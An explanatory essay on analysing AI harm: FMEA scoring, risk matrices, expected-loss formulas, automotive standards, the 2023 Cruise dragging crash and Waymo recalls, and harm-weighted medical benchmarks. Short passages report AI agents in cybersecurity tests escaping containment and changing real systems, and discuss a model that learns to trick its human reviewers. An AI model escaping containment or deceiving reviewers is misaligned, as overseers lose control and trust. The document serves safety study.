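# Analysing the real-world consequences of AI failure, escalation, misuse and out-of-bounds behaviour

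## What consequence analysis is and how it scores harm

Consequence analysis means listing the outcomes that could follow from an event and judging how bad each would be. Safety engineers have long done this for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. With artificial intelligence, the event may be a system failing, a system helping to escalate a conflict, a person misusing a system, or a system acting beyond the limits its operators set. The results inform decisions about a system's deployment scope (where, for whom, for which tasks and with how much autonomy it may operate) and its controls (the measures that prevent harm, detect it early or limit it).

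Safety standards commonly define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition, and most of the methods below score both probability and severity.

### From a fault to a harm

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes an ordinary error in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The technician does the wrong thing, even though each part seems to work when an engineer examines it alone.

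Suppose the job is on the brakes of a city bus, and the old procedure gives too low a torque for the bolts. The fault is the expired document that nobody removed from the assistant's files. The failure mode, or the way a function goes wrong, is that the assistant shows an expired procedure as current. Once the bus leaves the depot with loose bolts, there is a hazard, which is a state of the system that leads to harm under bad but possible conditions. Here the conditions are a wet road and a steep hill, and the harm is the crash. On a flat route the same bus might run for months without hurting anyone, so analysts judge severity (how bad the crash would be) separately from likelihood (how probable it is).

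The depot can add controls, such as deleting expired files, having a second mechanic check the torque, and testing the brakes before the bus carries passengers. If the brake test catches the loose bolts, the depot has had a near miss, an event that did little harm but could have done much more. Some risk still remains, which engineers call residual risk. Whether it is acceptable depends partly on society. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level differs between a commercial airliner and the same aircraft in military service.

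The controls can also fail together in a common-cause failure, where a single fault causes several failures. If the second mechanic looks up the torque in the same assistant, the expired file makes both the repair and the check wrong. If every depot in the country uses that assistant, the same file leads to loose brakes across the whole fleet.

Harm need not be physical. Pan and colleagues also cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about financial harm from an airline chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares. In both examples, the model's error rate alone is a poor guide to the damage, which depends on who acts on the answer and what they do with it. Touzet and colleagues similarly complain that much current testing of advanced AI measures only what a model can do. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, but it does not measure harm.

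### Failure, misuse, out-of-bounds behaviour and escalation

The brake case starts with a failure, in which the system does its job badly and nobody wants the outcome. Harm can also start in other ways, and how it starts changes what a control has to stop.

In misuse, a person causes the harm on purpose, and the system may work exactly as its developers designed it. Touzet and colleagues place misuse under threat modelling, which is risk modelling that includes an adversary. Adversaries adapt, so an analyst who assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same odds of success will underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in. For example, an attacker whose first 100 phishing messages fail will write the next one differently.

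Out-of-bounds behaviour originates in the AI system itself, when it acts beyond the task, access or environment that people gave it. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which AI agents (systems that carry out sequences of actions with software tools) got past their containment and affected real systems. An agent may perform every step of such a sequence competently, so higher accuracy would not solve the problem. Pan and colleagues propose limiting the agent's permissions through a control that sits outside the agent and that it cannot alter.

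Escalation is a chain of actions in which each step raises the level of conflict or damage. The harm comes from the exchange between the parties, and each step may look like a reasonable response to the one before. An analyst who scores each output separately can therefore miss the escalation.

Real incidents do not always fit into just one of these categories. Pan and colleagues sort failures by where they arise: in a technical component, in the loop of checks and stopping rules around it, in the agent's conduct, or in the wider network and its governance. They find all four in the cybersecurity tests. An agent found a network path out of the test, continued past the intended boundary and changed real systems, while the people running the evaluation had weak oversight of it.

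### Failure mode and effects analysis

The standard way to turn a story like the one about the brakes into a systematic list is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. Analysts start from the parts or functions of a system and work upwards to the consequences. (Event trees, by contrast, start from one initiating event and branch forward.) Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, set out the generic procedure in six steps, which the bus depot could follow like this:

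1. Write down what the system has to do, and break that into functions. The assistant has to find the right procedure, state it correctly and show its date.
2. For each function, name the failure modes. A bearing can crack; an assistant can return an expired procedure.
3. Look for the causes of each failure mode. Perhaps nobody deleted the old file, or the search tool ignores dates.
4. Trace the effects, first locally and then at the level of the whole system: a wrong torque figure, a bus with weak brakes, a collision.
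5. Score each failure mode for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detectability (D), usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means, confusingly, that the failure is hard to detect. The product S × O × D is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.
6. Propose actions that remove the risk or compensate for it, normally beginning with the highest numbers.

The trouble is in the fifth step. Here are two failure modes of the assistant with invented scores:

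| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows an expired brake procedure as current | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Leaves out a part number, so the technician has to search again | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

The first failure may kill someone and the second wastes a few minutes, yet a team that works down the list by number will treat them alike. An article in the trade magazine Quality Digest gives a more extreme example, in which scores of (10, 1, 9) and (1, 10, 9) both multiply to 90.

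The arithmetic is more at fault than the choice of scores. The scores are ranks, so a 10 is worse than a 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Multiplying them assumes that the distances between ranks are meaningful. It also means that a failure that could kill someone can get a low product because it is rare or easy to detect. Coarser scales do not help. Another Quality Digest article describes a company that cut its scale to four values (1, 3, 6 and 9), which left only 16 possible products for 64 different descriptions of a problem.

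According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, the American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint 2019 handbook with a table that assigns one of three priorities to each combination of scores. A table can give a severe failure top priority even when the product of its scores is small. But it still requires all three scores, and for AI the occurrence score is often a guess. For example, Touzet and colleagues extend FMEA to a model that has learned to trick its human reviewers. They rate the severity catastrophic, the occurrence "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection extremely low. Those ratings are a fair reason to investigate, but there is no record of past cases from which to derive the occurrence score.

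The brake example shows a second weakness of FMEA. Shefa and Topcu find it poorly suited to failures from unforeseen interactions, because analysts examine components one at a time. In their example, a power grid substation shuts down and its load moves to neighbours that the designers meant to operate independently, which then overload and fail in turn. The same concern led to systems-theoretic analysis, in which analysts look for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts.

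Pan and colleagues try to fix FMEA's shortcomings for AI by adding failure modes that arise between components, such as stale memory, facts lost when one agent summarises for another, and actions beyond an agent's authority. For each, they list typical causes, detection signals and controls. For unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions and a mistaken target, the signals include an attempt to run a destructive command, and the controls include a separate approval step for each action and a way to roll it back. The summary table has no column for severity or occurrence, so an engineer can use it to see what to watch for but not to decide which failure mode to address first.

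Language models can now draft FMEA tables. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that they speed up the writing and suggest failure modes, but that their estimates of severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent and need human checking. Automation therefore helps more with listing failure modes than with scoring them, which was already a weakness of FMEA.

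### The risk matrix and Cox's criticism

Many organisations skip the three scores and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends that each axis cover every outcome considered possible, typically in three to eight bands. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high, often with a colour. Users rate a hazard by placing it in a cell. The British government's National Risk Register uses a risk matrix to compare pandemics with cyberattacks.

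*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of these grids and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different size, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox in which a risk matrix ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small spill is rated negligible in severity and the large one marginal or critical. This makes the first leak a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much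 as the second. The ranking is wrong because the top frequency band is so wide that it treats weekly spills the same as spills that happen five times an hour.

Cox's harshest finding is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worse ones happen less often. A matrix with four cells is enough to show this. Both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. Hazards low on both axes are rated low risk, hazards high on both are rated high, and the two mixed cells are rated medium. Suppose that all the hazards lie on the line frequency = 0.75 − severity, and that risk is frequency times severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 then has frequency 0.65 and a risk of 0.065, and it lands in a medium cell. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, more than twice as much, but it lands in the low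 cell. The same reversal holds all along the line, because every hazard in a medium cell has a risk below 0.125 and every hazard inside the low cell has a risk above it. Someone who used the matrix to compare a medium hazard with a low one would therefore always rank them wrongly, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's argument on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order, although its low band held risks that differed a thousandfold. It ranked smaller risks above a larger one only after the researchers added four artificial data points that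 fitted the trend in the real ones. Two of those points landed in the medium band with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 sat in the low band.

We should expect the severity and frequency of harm to be negatively correlated. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk managers work hardest on the worst hazards and so make them rare. AI agents seem to fit this pattern, since Pan and colleagues describe agent failures as mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic.

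Vatanpour and colleagues give the usual defence of the matrix, which is that it gives people a structure for discussion. They argue that filling in the grid makes staff think about what could go wrong and how well they have prepared, and that the result can inform a decision but should not determine it. This seems right, but it justifies the discussion more than the ratings. A review of uncertainty methods for the European Food Safety Authority, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, credits matrices with transparency but also cites evidence that different people rate the same hazards in vastly different ways. One easy improvement, used by drinking-water planners in Alberta, Canada, is to fix the numerical scores and the risk formula first and let these determine where each hazard falls on the grid.

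### Expected loss

Where someone can supply actual probabilities and amounts, the ranks become unnecessary. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure turns into harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm when it happens. Expected loss is the probability of harm times E[S | H], because decisions that cause no harm add no loss. If harm can only follow a failure, the probability of harm is P(F) times P(H | F, A).

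In an invented example, a system makes a wrong decision 2 percent of the time, and a harmful decision costs $200,000 on average. Without human review, half of the errors do damage, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $2,000 per decision. Reviewers stop all but 5 percent of the errors from doing damage, which reduces the expected loss to 0.02 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $200. Review is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than $1,800 per decision. To get the same benefit from a better model alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

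The formula is useful mainly because it allows this comparison. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations spend too much on the first factor, the model, and too little on the second. They also show that if every wrong decision that takes effect does harm, the second factor equals the share of wrong decisions that take effect. Designers can influence that share directly with an approval step, an override or a faster alarm.

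The formula assumes that the failure rate does not depend on the automation level. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may be false, for instance if a firm tests a fully automated system more carefully. The formula also assumes that severity does not depend on automation, although an agent's errors can accumulate over many steps before anyone notices. Because it counts only harm that follows a failure, it gives a loss of zero when a system works perfectly for a criminal. Scoring misuse requires a different first factor, such as the probability that somebody attempts it.

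An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A system that loses $200,000 once in a thousand decisions and one that loses $200 million once in a million both have an expected loss of $200 per decision, but a company may survive only the former. Common-cause failures increase the risk of a ruinous loss because many decisions go wrong together, as in Srivastava and Sah's main case. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that revived old code, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah work backwards from this loss to a failure probability of about 0.98. That step is hard to accept because the probability of a loss cannot be worked out from a single occurrence, and a firm with a 1 percent chance of failure could have had the same loss.

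Nobody has yet estimated these factors across real deployments. Srivastava and Sah's lending example, in which human review cuts expected losses by 82 percent, also uses made-up inputs. For a proper test, they call for data on more than 500 incidents, the number of deployments those incidents came from, and logs of near misses, since incident reports omit failures that someone caught in time. Health-care AI has no system for reporting near misses as standardised as aviation's, which is mature and confidential.

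### Why learned components strain these methods

FMEA begins with a list of what each part should do, and both FMEA and the expected-loss formula require an estimate of how often the part fails. Machine learning makes both requirements harder to meet, according to the National Academies committee. Its report describes the field as of the end of 2024 and focuses on physical systems such as automated vehicles, health-care robots and the power grid, not chatbots.

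In conventional engineering each component has a written functional specification, but a learned component has a set of training examples instead. The set is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Engineers have to assume that the component behaves sensibly on inputs the examples don't cover, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, one image classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, a failure mode that an FMEA team could hardly have listed in advance.

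Failure rates are hard to estimate for a related reason. They depend on the setting as well as the system, so a change in deployment scope can mean the old figure is no longer valid. A medical imaging system that learned from patients at a university hospital may make more errors among military veterans or people in rural areas, even if its software hasn't changed. Systems that operate in what the committee calls open worlds, such as public roads, will also encounter things that no dataset included. Engineers can add a detector for novel objects, but they can test it only on novelties they have thought of, and they can't check before deployment whether those resemble the ones the system will encounter.

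The committee quantifies the gap by comparing 97 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with the error rate of one in a billion that National Academies gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's 3 percent error rate is 30 million times that baseline. The comparison is rough because it sets mistakes on single images against failures of a system, and because the 97 percent comes from a classifier published in 2019. Better classifiers narrow the gap, but they do not solve the problem of the missing specification.

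The committee accepts that the learned component will make errors and designs the rest of the system to cope with them. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and try again. Designers can divide the operating conditions into scenarios and require far lower error rates where a mistake would do the most harm, so that training accounts for severity. They can also add radar and lidar for when the camera fails. Redundancy works only if the parts fail independently, and a second AI model may not be a reliable backup for the first. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so two checkers that each miss one error in a hundred may both miss the same error far more often than one time in ten thousand.

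## The Cruise driverless-car crash of 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The car drove on because of a manoeuvre that Cruise's engineers had designed to make it safer after a crash, so the case is a good test of how the car industry lists and rates consequences.

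### How carmakers rate a hazard

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. In its hazard analysis (ISO, 2018), engineers work through driving situations to identify hazards, classify each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, and then set a safety goal for it. The classes below follow the wording of Jama Software's *A Complete Guide to Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL)* (2023).

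| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe to life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable (most drivers could prevent injury) |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
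| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

The standard then assigns each combination an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. A combination whose three class numbers add up to 10 gets D, 9 gets C, 8 gets B and 7 gets A. If the total is below 7 or any class is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

A power-steering fault that suddenly swings a car into oncoming traffic could kill (S3), the car is in traffic on almost every trip (E4), and no driver could correct the fault in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the steering needs level D. A fault that is just as deadly and hard to correct, but only on an icy mountain bend where the car seldom goes, is rated S3, E2 and C3. These add up to 8, which gives level B.

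Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would hurt someone, not how often the fault occurs, so ISO 26262 avoids the guess about failure rates that FMEA requires. Engineers start from the situation and the harm, and the resulting level determines how hard they must work to make the fault rare. But the method shares a weakness with the risk matrix, because an uncontrollable, fatal hazard can drop from level D to level A if the situation is rare.

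Controllability is the class that changes most when nobody is driving. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that it means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. Other people's actions occasionally count too, such as a pedestrian jumping out of the way, an example given by the consultancy Kugler Maag. If a car's brakes pull to one side and a driver can easily correct this by steering, the fault might be rated S3, E4 and C1, for a total of 8 and level B. With nobody in the driver's seat, the same fault becomes C3, and the level rises to D. A remote operator could lower the C rating somewhat, but only by reacting faster than the harm develops.

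### Harm without a fault

Even a car built to level D throughout can hurt someone while every part works as specified. A camera in perfect condition may be unable to distinguish a pedestrian against a low sun, or a specification may omit a situation altogether. ISO 26262 does not cover such cases because it deals with malfunctions. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what a system can perceive or do even when nothing has broken. Under this standard, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then redesign the system to deal with the known hazardous scenarios and use testing to discover the unknown ones.

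The Cruise crash belongs under the second standard. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events from Exponent's analysis and a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators.

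Cruise commissioned both reports, which is an obvious limitation. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. On that assumption, the passages that count against the company are more credible than the rest.

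### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After their light turned green, a woman began to cross at the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

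| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, apart from intermittent detections. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands. |
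| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with the woman underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to move again. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

Quinn Emanuel's report emphasises that none of this would have happened if the Nissan, whose driver fled the scene, had not hit the woman first. Koopman agrees that this is narrowly true but identifies several moments when the Cruise car could have done better. It more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for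 collisions between other road users. When she came into the Cruise car's lane after being hit, immediate braking would still have avoided any contact.

The car's share of the blame for the first impact is debatable. Exponent's analysis suggests that a human driver could not have reacted so fast at the last moment, though it concedes that some drivers would have braked or swerved on seeing the accident in the next lane. The dragging is harder to excuse because, as Exponent acknowledges, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

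The car drove on because its software classified the collision as a side impact. The software based this on the woman's last tracked position, and by then the tracking was poor. The car's own body also blocked its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) from much of the area where she was. Carrier Management (2024) summarises Exponent's findings as three errors that together led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop. The errors concerned where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

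The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as a person. The car finally stopped because her body resisted its motion, which made a wheel spin, and the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing down. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### The consequence that the design left out

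After a collision, the Cruise car was supposed to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Despite the name, this only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard because someone may run into it or it may block an ambulance, and pulling over was meant to control that hazard.

Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car or right next to it. Both investigations excluded safety engineering from their scope, so we have to infer what Cruise's hazard analysis contained from how the car behaved. It started moving a twentieth of a second after it stopped, without checking for a trapped person. Even if the hazard analysis listed the risk of dragging someone while pulling over, the design did not account for it.

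An analysis under ISO 26262 could easily have missed this too. Moving off with a person under the car is plainly S3 and C3. But people are hardly ever under a moving car, so an analyst might choose E1, which gives only level A, or E0, which gives no level. Exposure should be assessed for the situations in which the pull-over manoeuvre is used, not averaged over all driving. The manoeuvre happens after collisions, and just after a car has hit a pedestrian, a person underneath it is quite likely.

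The car had enough information to tell that this was such a situation. It had braked for something in the road ahead, which its software presumed might be a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Koopman argues that after hitting such an object, a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests, as alternatives, waiting for a remote operator's confirmation or keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is still developing.

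Cruise had remote operators, contractors in Arizona who connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then it was already pulling over. The software did not wait for the operators, so they could not serve as a check. Koopman suggests that public pressure may explain this design. That August, stalled Cruise cars had clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach, and the company had faced heavy criticism for blocking traffic. If Koopman is right, the designers were reducing a frequent nuisance by accepting the risk of a rare but terrible injury. Waiting a minute or two after each collision would have done little harm by comparison.

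### What Cruise told regulators, and what it cost

Cruise also misjudged the severity of the crash at first. Twenty minutes after the impact, its incident team labelled the event a minor collision, relying on the remote operators' description. The team did not raise the label to a major accident with injury until 11:31 that night, about two hours after the crash. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman finds no sign that anyone at Cruise did. He also believes that the remote operators knew of the dragging almost at once, but this is less certain because Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

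By 3:45 the next morning, a message in Cruise's internal chat stated that the car had pulled forward with the woman under it. Later that day, Cruise staff met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars. The DMV says the staff did not disclose the dragging and that it learned of it from another agency. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers attribute this partly to a poor internet connection and partly to the staff's failure to raise the subject. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise, while journalists saw a version that ended at impact. Cruise omitted the dragging from its written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, one day and ten days after the crash. More than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time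 of the discussions with officials.

Cruise did not ground its cars after the crash. Its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare "edge case" and pointed to the fleet's overall safety record. The DMV had already asked Cruise in August to halve the fleet after a collision with a fire truck. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because it had not disclosed the dragging at the meeting. Cruise then halted its driverless service, and on 2 November it recalled 950 vehicles. Such a recall normally means a change to the software, which every car in the fleet shares.

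Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. The company dismissed nine other executives and, in December 2023, laid off 24 percent of its staff. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the agencies investigating the company by January 2024. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, which ended the service. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose, more than the crash itself, forced the shutdown. This seems plausible given the DMV's stated reasons, although a regulator that had all the facts on the first day might still have restricted cars that could drive off with a person underneath.

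### One fault in thousands of cars

Unlike a human driver's bad habit, a gap in driving software affects every car that runs it, which makes it a common-cause failure across the fleet. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project and now operates in 15 American metropolitan areas, has had several such failures since 2025.

One involved school buses in Atlanta and Austin, where Waymo cars drove past stopped buses with their red lights flashing and their stop arms out. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date of the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Updating an entire fleet can be much faster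 than retraining thousands of drivers, but if the fix is incomplete, every car still has the problem.

The same pattern appeared on freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it recalled almost 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes how its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into work zones. The company's filing listed more than a dozen such cases. Waymo later resumed the rides. Then, on 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, as we would expect if they shared a fault. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

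From 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, citing an "imminent hazard" to the public from repeated incursions into zones where people were working. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that surface-street service continued. The DMV had taken away Cruise's driverless permits altogether in 2023, but it barred Waymo only from the type of road where it had found the hazard. Waymo went further and stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which makes sense because its cars use the same software in every state.

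Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. They cover all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report with a lower count of 3,871 and adds that Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes. Until that remedy is ready, the main control is keeping driverless cars off freeways.

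Operating limits can also be temporary. In April 2026, California adopted new rules that strengthen the DMV's oversight and enforcement, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules let local officials use geofencing, a digital boundary on the map, to limit driverless cars' access to an area during an emergency, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) explains. Such a boundary can protect people even when the cars' software fails to recognise the emergency.

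### What the crash rates show

These faults have to be set against a strong overall record. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, and its figures run to June 2026, after 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
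| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. It counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires, and human drivers' crashes using police records. It weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

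The any-injury benchmark is adjusted upward because an estimated 32 percent of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction to 74 percent, so most of the reduction would remain. The benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so it compares Waymo with current traffic rather than with a careful driver. The data do not include significant snowfall, and Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day.

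An outside study reached a similar conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. People often fail to report crashes they should, so this comparison probably understates the difference.

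IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) shows that the advantage varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. The study also identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a rate for them, because companies do not have to report their mileage and only Waymo volunteered it. Outsiders therefore still cannot use this method to check the safety record that Cruise's chief executive cited in 2023. Teoh and colleagues add that reading crash descriptions by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

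The two studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the roads they cover, but much weaker evidence about any particular rare hazard. If some type of accident has never happened in 271.3 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 90 million miles, at the 95 percent confidence level. Crash rates also leave out near misses. A car that passes a stopped school bus or drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crashes, which slightly improves the published rate.

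These figures also can't settle the dispute over freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

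## Scoring model errors by harm in medicine and air traffic control

Tests of language models usually report accuracy, which counts every error the same. If the answer key says "5 mg", a model that writes "50 mg" loses one point, and a model that writes "5 milligrams" may also lose one point. Several research teams now weight errors by how much harm they could do, in tests that cover medical advice, air traffic control and the unequal treatment of different groups.

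### How specialists rated medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) presents a test built from questions that doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists electronically. Three physicians picked 149 promising consultations from a database of 4,356 and changed details that could identify patients. The final test has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

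In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication. Wu and colleagues give this as an example of a weaker answer.

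Scoring such answers required a list of what a doctor might plausibly do in each case. Eight language models generated 17,278 actions, which a physician condensed to 4,249 with the help of AI. Three board-certified physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more, which the doctor should take, is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less, which the doctor should not take, is an error of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 indicate severe errors, 2 and 8 moderate ones, and 3 and 7 mild ones. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

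A separate language model compares each answer with the list. Its judgments matched those of physicians about as well as the physicians' judgments matched each other (0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### Severe harm comes mostly from omissions

Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors, so a test that only checks what a model wrote would miss most of them.

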